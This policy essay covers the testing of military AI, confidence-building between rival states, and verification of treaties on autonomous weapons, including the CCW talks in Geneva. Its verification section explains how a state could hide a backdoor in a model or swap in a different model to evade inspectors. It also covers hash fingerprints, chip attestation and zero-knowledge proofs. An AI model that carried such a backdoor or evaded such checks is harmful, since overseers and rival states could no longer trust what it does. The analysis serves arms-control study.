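The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It also requires new testing if the system's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. This partly addresses the problem of ageing evidence, but only if testers notice the change. The directive covers weapon systems, so an agent that only advises a headquarters may fall outside it.

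The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, issued in November 2024, covers military AI more broadly. It calls for testing and monitoring throughout a system's life and for named senior officers responsible for AI. The ministry's 2026 definition of test and evaluation, which Richard and colleagues cite, includes assuring that systems are safe and fit for purpose.

How well such rules work depends on the organisations that apply them. In the United States, the independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by more than half, on the grounds that the office did redundant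 work and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts.

A year later, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. Remaining staff had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. They told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These employees have an interest in keeping the office large, but their heavier workload is itself plausible evidence for their claim,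 since staff numbers fell sharply.

The office also lost access to some of its evidence. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that the Pentagon had ended all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the office. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. In its covering letter, GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data instead of relying on the institute's. An assurance case that draws on several years of results is hard to maintain if the records are held by a contractor whose work can stop suddenly.

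POGO counted 99 programmes removed from the office's oversight list. GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter list, so the staff cuts may not explain all the reduction. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of programmes on a faster purchasing route that skips some traditional steps. The office's staff now fear that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

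In June 2026 the office was still analysing how many people it needed. That August, a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

On 25 June 2026, five days before GAO published its findings, the Pentagon promised rigorous testing of Agent Network, its system of AI agents for commanders. To keep that promise for agents with memory, testers would have to repeat trials, compare behaviour over time and reopen approvals, which takes more people than a single test before delivery. The military services and developers also employ testers, so the cuts to one office don't make this impossible. But tests by an organisation that wants to deliver the system can't replace an independent judgement of the results.

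### Whether to field early or wait

Delaying a new system leaves troops with older equipment, and the enemy may field a similar system first. Kapusta and colleagues argue that the Pentagon must field AI faster to remain competitive, and that clear assurance requirements can speed up the process. An imperfect system can still be better than the tired officers or old software it would replace.

Fielding a system sooner can be the safer choice. Suppose a route-planning tool has an 80% chance of working, and would save two supply trucks a month from ambush if it did. Delaying it for six more months of testing would lose an expected 9.6 trucks. If the tool is faulty, fielding it now would lose five extra trucks before officers noticed and withdrew it, but with a 20% chance of a fault, the expected loss is one truck. Fielding it now is therefore the better choice, particularly if the extra tests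 might miss the fault anyway.

The calculation works because officers can withdraw the tool and limit the damage. If a faulty system shoots down an airliner or attacks another state's warship, withdrawing it doesn't undo the harm, and the other state may already have responded. Browne and Bailey accept that thorough testing takes time and money but consider it worthwhile given the possible consequences of failure in combat. Supporters of early fielding can reply that waiting may also cause irreversible harm, since a ship without a fast enough defence may sink. The decision then depends on how likely each disaster is, and the available evidence may be too weak to establish that.

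Early use produces evidence that no test range can supply, including how tired officers behave and how real data differ from simulated data, but it reveals little about rare disasters. After 300 uses without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. That limit may be low enough for a tool that drafts supply requests, but it is far too high for a system that could start a war.

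An armed force can gain some of this evidence at lower risk by fielding a system in stages. It might first run a planning agent alongside a staff without showing anyone its plans, then let officers use its advice, and only later let it take actions that they can reverse. The first stage would show how the agent handles real messages, but not whether officers would trust it too much. Each new stage therefore needs its own claims and evidence. It should also begin with a few units, because copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason.

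## Confidence-building between states that cannot fully predict their own systems

An armed force that fields a system in stages accepts some risk and can withdraw the system if it goes wrong. Neighbouring states face the same risk without agreeing to it, and they can't read the assurance case. Governments have long used confidence-building measures to manage similar dangers from one another's ships, aircraft and missiles.

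### From the hotline to rules at sea

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre explain the reasoning in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Both governments accepted that war might come, but they wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision, not an accident or a misunderstanding.

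The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement applied this idea to warships that shadowed each other. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the two navies ways to signal the presence of submarines and the movements of surface ships, and required them to consult regularly. Three years later, the Helsinki conference made confidence-building a formal part of European diplomacy. Puscas (2022), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the first European measures, under which 35 states exchanged information, notified each other of military activities and observed them.

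Confidence-building measures have a mixed record. Puscas lists as common problems that states implement them selectively, deceive each other, or change course when domestic politics change. The United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements. However, both sides mostly avoided firearms, as those agreements required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths.

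Most confidence-building measures assume that a state knows how its own forces will behave. A navy that announces a passage for Tuesday knows the route because an admiral ordered it. The captain can follow a broad instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can explain afterwards why the ship turned. Captains sometimes disobey or misunderstand orders, so the assumption does not always hold. It is much less reliable for a learned model, because the model's owner often has only a failure rate measured under other conditions.

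### What learned models change

Suppose a defence ministry sincerely assures its neighbour that its patrol drones will not cross the border. Its testers have shown that a drone crosses on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. At 20 flights a day, or 7,300 a year, that bound still allows about seven crossings a year. The ministry could promise a maximum rate instead, but the drones may exceed it after the developers retrain the model or in a crisis, which could bring jamming and unusual traffic.

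When a drone does cross, the neighbour has to judge whether someone sent it. Let q be the chance, on a given day, that the other government has ordered a crossing, and f the chance that a drone strays without an order. If an ordered drone always crosses, then

P(order, given a crossing) = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

If the chance of a deliberate crossing (q) is 1% and the chance of an accidental one (f) is 1 in 10,000, a crossing that occurs is 99% likely to be deliberate. If f is also 1%, that probability falls to 50%. The neighbour doesn't know f, and the drone's owner may not know it either. A telephone call explaining that the crossing was a mistake may not settle the matter, because a government that had ordered it might make the same call.

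Horowitz and Scharre point out that human crews don't always act as their leaders wish, so states already face ambiguity about whether another state's leaders intended an action. With an autonomous system, it may be unclear whether any human intended it. Commanders may also be unable to recall a system that has lost its communication link. The Battle of New Orleans took place after negotiators had signed a peace treaty because the news travelled slowly, and a drone out of contact could similarly keep fighting after a ceasefire.

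AI can also mislead the state interpreting events. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that American forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because US intelligence indicated it carried nuclear weapons components. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source said the intelligence report "almost started a war". The account rests on four anonymous sources, and US Central Command did not immediately comment. If the account is accurate, Beijing would have correctly seen a boarding as a deliberate American act, although the reason for it was false.

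### Rival systems that have never met

Before a crisis, each state tests its systems against its own assumptions about the rival's, because the rival's real software is secret. The two states' systems may therefore first interact during an encounter at sea.

Horowitz and Scharre cite a case from online bookselling to show that even simple programs can interact in unexpected ways. Two sellers on Amazon let software set the price of a book about flies. One program repeatedly set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by

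0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price of $100 passes $20 million in about 52 rounds, and the book eventually reached $23.7 million. Each program did what its owner wanted. Testing either one against a fixed price would have revealed nothing wrong, because the growth came from the two programs reacting to each other.

Patrol systems could escalate in a similar way. If each side's software sends 20% more drones than it sees on the other side, ten drones become more than 60 after ten responses. An engineer can find this problem by reading the rules, because they are short. Learned models have no such rules to compare, and an agent that remembers earlier encounters may respond differently each time.

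A navy can build a simulated opponent from recordings of a rival's past behaviour, but those recordings come mostly from peacetime, and the rival has good reason to hide its wartime settings. Joint trials would produce better evidence, though each side would learn how to provoke or evade the other's system.

### What the proposals would require

Horowitz and Scharre offered their list of measures as ideas for further study and described the drawbacks of each. Puscas's 2022 paper launched a UNIDIR project that mapped the risks in a 2023 study and then turned to possible measures. Puscas suggested that measures could apply to development and testing, to particular uses or to conduct in a conflict. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) recorded proposals from a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley organised. The proposals included crisis hotlines, incident sharing,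 published descriptions of models and their limits, joint red teaming and shared evaluations.

The table compares the main proposals with the methods available to support them.

| Proposal | What a state needs to show | What current methods supply |
|---|---|---|
| Common testing standards | A pass predicts behaviour in use | Error bounds for simple recognisers, but no accepted tests for agents |
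| Incident reporting | What the system did and why | Good records of actions, weaker evidence of causes |
| Rules for vehicles that meet | The vehicle keeps its distance and does not fire first | Runtime monitors for distance, but weak evidence about recognising an attack |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | The vehicle stays out | Runtime monitors, if position readings are correct |
| Human control of nuclear launch | No automatic route leads to a launch | Inspection of the design, but little evidence about AI warnings |

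*Testing standards* could begin with governments stating publicly that testing matters, or describing their procedures without releasing results. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other states to carry them out without publishing its own. A common standard would go further. States could probably agree on record-keeping first, such as reporting every test attempt, the source of the trials and the version of the model. They would find it harder to agree on a pass mark for a planning agent, because researchers haven't yet settled how to measure such agents.

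A standard that works also helps a rival build better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre accept that a state must weigh the danger of a rival's AI being reliable against the danger of it being accident-prone. Most states would presumably prefer a rival's early-warning system to be reliable, but they may not want the same of a system that guides missiles to their ships.

*Incident reporting* depends on working out what happened, and there may be little time to do so. American and Chinese experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Even with full records, engineers might need days to replay an agent's decisions and still not find the cause. But leaders know immediately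 whether they gave an order, and they can say so over a hotline before anyone understands the fault. They can also ground every drone of the same type and order their other units to hold. The rival can see some of these actions for itself, and a government that was planning an attack would be reluctant to ground its own aircraft.

*Rules for autonomous vehicles* have the best technical support. Horowitz and Scharre propose an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, partly because other states can observe a drone's behaviour but not its code. A runtime monitor is also well suited to enforcing a rule about distance. If two uncrewed boats approach head-on, each travelling at 10 metres per second and able to slow by 0.5 metres per second squared, each needs 100 metres to stop. If both brake when they are 500 metres apart, they stop 300 metres apart.

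If only one boat brakes, it stops after 20 seconds. By then the other has travelled 200 metres and the gap has shrunk to 200 metres, so the moving boat hits the stopped one 20 seconds later. Neither navy's monitor can guarantee a safe distance by itself, so the navies need a shared rule, such as both turning right, and evidence that both boats follow it.

A rule about firing is harder to support. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that if every state declared that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, the result could be stable. Whether it is stable depends on how well the ships recognise an attack. If rival ships meet 5,000 times a year and each ship wrongly detects incoming fire once in 10,000 meetings, the two fleets should expect one unprovoked shot a year. The other ship has then really been fired upon, so under its own rule it shoots back. Showing that false detections are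 rarer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without one, in conditions like those at sea.

States could also mark autonomous vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals, but a software update can change a vehicle's autonomy without changing its markings. Markings help only if states have little reason to lie and others understand them correctly, and operators have sometimes misunderstood even their own automated systems. Areas closed to autonomous vehicles are easier to monitor, but the places where they would be most useful are often disputed territory.

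A technically sound rule can also fail when combatants have an incentive to break it. For centuries, prize law governed how warships could stop and seize merchant ships. Submarine crews in the First World War could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so they abandoned it.

*Nuclear limits* depend less on predicting a model, because they keep the model out of the decision. Horowitz and Scharre discuss a commitment to keep humans in control of every launch and a ban on uncrewed bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. Some states may refuse, because a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in a first strike may want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system reportedly made retaliation partly automatic. Most states that would sign already intend to keep humans in control, so they lose little if another signatory cheats.

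A commitment to keep humans in control of launch doesn't cover the advice those humans receive. No nuclear power has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so a learned warning system has no real examples to train on, and testers can't be sure that simulated attacks resemble real ones. If the warning is wrong and a leader has six minutes to respond, a person will still make the decision, but on false information. A useful commitment would also cover how governments test and check AI warnings, which again requires evidence about a model.

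### Why the best evidence is the hardest to share

Rivals have little reason to believe a ministry that announces an error rate below 1 in 1,000, since a ministry with a worse system could announce the same figure. The claim is more convincing if the ministry also releases the test images, the failures and the conditions in which they occurred. Outsiders could then check whether the tests were difficult and whether the error rate was calculated correctly.

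An enemy could learn from the same release how to defeat the system, for example by moving launchers at night or covering them with a particular netting. Access to the model itself would be even more persuasive, but would also make it easier for the enemy to find new weaknesses. Evidence about safe fallbacks has the same problem, because an enemy who knows what triggers a fallback can trigger it on purpose.

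Horowitz and Scharre's compromise is to share high-level procedures and keep the technical details secret. That protects the system but gives outsiders little to check. States can more freely share evidence about failures that neither side can exploit, such as mistaking an airliner for a bomber in peacetime. Demonstrations can also help without revealing code. For example, a navy could invite observers to watch its boats give way to other vessels, as states have invited observers to exercises since the Helsinki Final Act. But they would see only the situations the host chose, and the host could change the software afterward.

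### What states have agreed

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. The declaration isn't legally binding. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Among other things, endorsing states agree to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration doesn't set a standard that systems must meet in testing or a procedure for checking compliance. The February version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November text dropped that passage.

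The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced a separate series of non-binding texts. The United States and China both supported the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a blueprint that included human control over nuclear decisions, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

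The United States and China held their first official AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes it as a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

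China and the United States each issued their own text of the commitments from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to establish an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The ministry adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The White House wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it uses the Trump administration's preferred term "super intelligence". Neither passage defines an incident, names the offices that will run the channel or sets a time limit for a reply. Without a shared definition, one government might report only an attack by a rogue agent, while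 the other expected to hear about a chatbot's error in an intelligence report.

The Shenzhen talks in November 2026 produced a broader promise with less in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, Bessent said the agreement covered only major military operations. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first version of the rule but probably not the second.

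Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", with no specific mention of military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's account is good evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but neither country's officers can yet look up what the other government expects.

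Experts working unofficially have made more detailed proposals. The American and Chinese group that warned about short decision times also wants both governments to put nuclear systems off limits to AI interference and require human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Such experts can explore ideas without committing their governments, but putting the ideas into practice takes officials who understand the technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

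### Modest measures and false confidence

Supporters of modest measures can point out that the US-Soviet hotline required no agreement about how either side's missiles worked. More ambitious arrangements are also scarce. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. It also suggests that agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than other agreements on AI or nuclear weapons. If states wait until they can reliably predict agents, they could have no communication channel when the first serious incident occurs.

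Critics worry that governments will mistake a promise for a solution. A ministry might cite a declaration on testing as a reason to trust its own systems, or a state might cut back its defences because it believed a rival was following a code of conduct. A state can also keep endorsing a commitment after it becomes less able to meet it. The United States still endorses rigorous testing, though it has cut the Pentagon's independent testing office.

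Overstating a system's reliability makes an accident look more like an attack. In the border example, if a ministry persuades its neighbour that its drones stray once in 10,000 days when the true figure is once in 100, the neighbour will be 99% sure that a crossing was deliberate. It should be only 50% sure, and would have been safer with no assurance. A hotline carries less of this risk because leaders use it mainly to report their own orders, which they know, rather than to predict how a model will behave.

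States could reduce the danger by disclosing their uncertainty along with their test results. A ministry might warn its neighbour that its drones sometimes stray over the border when they lose satellite navigation, and agree in advance how both sides will respond. Some governments would abuse this by blaming deliberate incursions on software. The neighbour can limit this by counting the crossings and asking the ministry to ground the drones until it has fixed the fault.

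## Arms control when compliance depends on software behaviour

A ministry that promises to ground its drones when they stray can withdraw that promise at any time. States usually want arms control agreements to be harder to abandon than that, and many agreements let each side check whether the other is complying. Cold War nuclear arms treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites could photograph. A learned model is a file of numbers stored inside a vehicle, so two drones that look identical can carry different models.

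### Limits on behaviour, process and visible things

States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in UN talks in Geneva for more than ten years. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft discussed by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), combines three kinds of rule. The first limits behaviour by prohibiting the use of such weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". The second concerns process, and under it states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations. Under the third, states should keep the weapons inside a defined perimeter, and outsiders can at least partly observe whether they do.

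| Type of rule | Example | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on behaviour | No system whose effects people cannot predict | What the model will do in the conditions of use, that the fielded weapons run that model, and that nobody has changed it |
| Duty of process | Test every system to an agreed standard | That the tests took place, that the records include failed attempts, and that the tested version is the one in service |
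| Limit on visible things | At most 200 armed drones, none within 50 km of the border | How many there are, where they are and what they carry |

Limits on visible features are the easiest to check because they don't depend on the software. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest regulating size, weight or payload, or restricting computing hardware. Limits on what can be seen or counted can reduce the danger even when nobody knows how often a system fails. For example, if each patrol flight strays over a border with an unknown probability p, N flights produce N × p crossings on average, so a treaty that halves the number of flights also halves the average number of crossings, whatever p is.

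A state could comply with a limit of 200 armed drones and still fill all 200 with badly tested software. Autonomy is also hard to see, since the same drone can fly under remote control one day and choose its own targets the next. Limits on computing hardware suit very large models, which take data centres full of processors to train, but a target recogniser with a few million parameters needs only a few graphics cards. Compliance with restrictions on targets is visible only after an attack. If a treaty allows attacks only on tanks and radars, that restriction exists only in software until the wreckage shows what a weapon hit.

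An inspector can check that a state did the testing it promised by reading the records of every test attempt, questioning staff and rerunning a random sample of the tests. Whether that testing is good evidence that the weapon will behave well depends on the quality of the testing standard, and no accepted standard exists for AI agents.

A limit on behaviour addresses the danger directly, but it is much harder to inspect. The draft rule applies to a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of their use", so the same missile might comply when searching an empty strait for ten minutes but not when searching a busy port all day. An inspector who visits an arsenal in peacetime can't know where a commander will later fire the missile. The rule also has no threshold, so two states could agree that a weapon's error rate is 1 in 1,000 and disagree about whether the weapon is legal.

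### Checking a limit on behaviour, step by step

A treaty could allow armed patrol drones to fire without human approval only if they mistake a civilian vessel for an attacker less than once in 10,000 encounters. To verify compliance, an inspector from the rival state would have to obtain the model, show that it meets this limit, and show that the drones in service run the same model and that nobody has updated it since.

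*Obtaining the model* means obtaining the network file, the code that prepares the camera images, the confidence threshold for firing, and any rules that restrict the model's choices, since all of these affect the drone's behaviour. The inspector also needs the same processor, or an exact imitation of it, because differences in rounding can change a network's answers. The owner will be reluctant to hand all this to a possible enemy.

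By the formula for clean runs, showing that the model has the property would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a mistake. A drone that met 20 vessels a day would need about four years to complete them. Simulation is faster, but each state has only part of the information needed to build a realistic simulation. The owner doesn't know how the rival's ships would behave in a war, and the rival won't reveal it. Mathematical proofs cover only small changes to particular images. A dishonest owner could also hide a backdoor that no feasible inspection would find.

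*Showing that the drones run it* depends partly on sampling. If 50 of 1,000 drones carry a different model, an inspector who checks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only five drones carry it, the chance falls to about 26%.

*Showing that nobody has updated the model* is difficult because updates are quick. A recogniser with 3.6 million parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3.6 megabytes, so a one-megabit-per-second radio link could deliver a replacement in about half a minute. An inspector who counts 100 missile silos can be fairly sure that there won't be 200 next week, but an inspector who approves a model can't be as sure that the same model will be running the next day.

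Nobody can yet show that the model has the property, even if the owner cooperates fully, because there is no way to measure the model's error rate in the conditions of a future war. A narrower rule may be verifiable. If ordinary code blocks every shot outside a set area, the inspector can read and test that code, although the block still depends on the drone having correct position readings.

The check for updates fails because the owner can comply throughout peacetime and load a different model on the first day of fighting. States could store the approved model in memory that nobody can rewrite, and seal it. The owner would then be unable to correct the model's faults or adapt it to new camouflage, and would probably break the seal in a war. A broken seal would give the other side some warning, provided its inspectors were still there to see it.

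### Proving which model is running

Cryptography is most useful to an inspector for checking that the fielded model is the one that was tested. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same fingerprint. The inspector can therefore record the fingerprint H(θ) of the tested model, where θ stands for all its parameters, and later compare it with the fingerprint from each drone.

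A drone with a different model could simply store the right fingerprint and send it back. To prevent this, a security chip in the drone has to calculate the fingerprint from the model in memory. The inspector also sends a fresh random number r, and the chip replies with

sign(H(θ), r)

which is a digital signature on both values that only this chip can produce. The random number shows that the reply is new, and the signature shows which chip it came from.

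The reply is only as trustworthy as the hardware, because the owner might extract the chip's secret key, or leave the approved computer running and connect the weapon to a second one. Inspectors would also have to examine the wiring, and both states would have to trust whoever made the chip. More frequent checks would reveal updates sooner, but they need a communication link, and armed forces would probably switch off any link that could give away a drone's position.

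Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner could prove that the model with fingerprint h gives the answer y for the image x, without disclosing the model:

there is a θ such that H(θ) = h and f_θ(x) = y

Repeating this over a test set would give inspectors a reliable score without revealing the weights. The owner would have to commit to the fingerprint before seeing the images, because otherwise it could train a model specially for the test. Such proofs take far more computing than running the network, so they suit a test centre better than a drone in flight. They also can't show that the test images resemble what the drone will meet in a war.

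These methods establish which model is running, but a model that behaves badly can still pass them all. An approved recogniser's fingerprint does not change when it mistakes fishing boats for attackers in fog. A backdoored model's fingerprint also stays the same when the backdoor is triggered, because the trigger is in the input image, not the model file.

Agents that keep a memory cause a further problem. A fingerprint that leaves out the memory still matches after months of stored notes have changed what the agent does, but one that includes it changes every day and no longer matches anything the inspectors approved.

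Proof that drones run identical software is still useful when there is good evidence of how that software behaves. If inspectors have thoroughly tested one copy of a simple recogniser, they can apply the results to every drone with the same software fingerprint, as long as the hardware and conditions match. Without such evidence, they would know only that the drones run the same software and share whatever unknown faults it has.

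### The trade-off between transparency and security

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, describe monitoring as a trade-off. One side needs transparency to verify that the other is complying, but transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the monitoring side could exploit in an arms race or a war. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without endangering the side being monitored.

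A satellite photograph shows how many missile silos a country has without showing how to defeat the missiles inside. With a learned model, the access needed to expose cheating may reveal too much, because the weights and test failures that an inspector needs would also help an enemy defeat the system.

The two states could limit the information inspectors receive. Inspectors might bring sealed test images, watch the host's computer run them, and see only a pass or a fail. Nuclear disarmament researchers have built prototypes that similarly measure a warhead and show only a red or a green light. But a pass or fail can still reveal a lot about a recogniser. If all the test images show launchers under a certain netting and the result is a fail, the inspectors have learned that the netting hides launchers from the recogniser.

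The Geneva talks already reflect this reluctance. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day of the experts' work, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data. The December 2025 draft did not include inspections. States would investigate incidents internally and could choose to exchange practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

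### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), which left open whether the result would be a binding treaty.

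The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair presented the result at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcribed automatically as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The transcript is not an official record, and some of its wording may be slightly wrong.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's description of the weapons it covers, which link weapons with other technology and can recognise, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, who wrote the analysis, points out that a sensor in a network might count as part of such a weapon merely because it could supply targeting data. The weapon's parts could also change from one attack to the next, which would leave an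 inspector with no fixed object to examine.

The December 2025 draft contained the ban on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate, but did not separately require weapons to be predictable or reliable. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that some participants in an informal meeting in January 2026 asked to restore previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Such language was back in the July draft, which, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

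Delegations disagreed about these terms. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation accepted that many others wanted "predictable" and "explainable" in the text, but pointed out that the words have separate technical meanings. It also wanted "realistic" put back before "simulations". The day before the report's adoption, the chair acknowledged that some states didn't regard certain terms in the paragraph as agreed legal language, and added an explanation of them, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

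In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained a redraft that removed the word "adequate", which was considered ambiguous, and required a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. Though vague, the word acknowledged that predictability comes in degrees. Since no learned model is perfectly predictable, states would still have to decide how much predictability is enough. When summarising the adopted report, the chair emphasised people's ability to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

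The chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing from the revised draft. Under the December version, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. The deletion matters for treaty verification because inspectors can visit factories and stores before a war but can usually check a rule on use only after an attack.

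The Red Cross considered the July draft a good enough basis for a treaty but wanted to add two rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the Red Cross struggled to imagine realistic combat in which they would not risk breaking the law, for example by attacking wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes, whereas a tank is much less likely to change status. Both rules would reduce how many difficult judgements a model has to make, so they would help even if nobody could certify its judgement.

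### Who wants a treaty

Campaigners' counts of support depend on what they count as support. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states that had supported a binding instrument in general, but 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Among the 26 countries that spoke most at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

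Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. At the preparatory meeting, Austria warned that without a treaty each state might interpret the law differently. Russia said at the same meeting that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It also wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. China supported further development of rules by consensus.

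Both camps accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Under those laws, each state decides in its own legal review whether a weapon's effects are predictable enough. A treaty could replace these separate judgements with a common test. Engineers could probably devise one for a simple recogniser used in a narrow setting, but they don't yet know what a test for a planning agent should measure.

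Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that before the Review Conference of November 2026, seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes these 98 more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

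The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States, Russia and others opposed one. Members instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and will decide whether it should be binding after the drafting is complete. The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new task goes further than the old one because the experts can now draft an instrument and not only its elements. But any state that opposes a binding text can still block it in 2028.

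### Treaties that worked with little inspection

Inspections may matter less than this suggests. Another protocol to the same convention bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It doesn't limit a laser's power, and no inspectors enforce it, yet Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions don't require formal inspections either, although states must report on eliminating their stockpiles.

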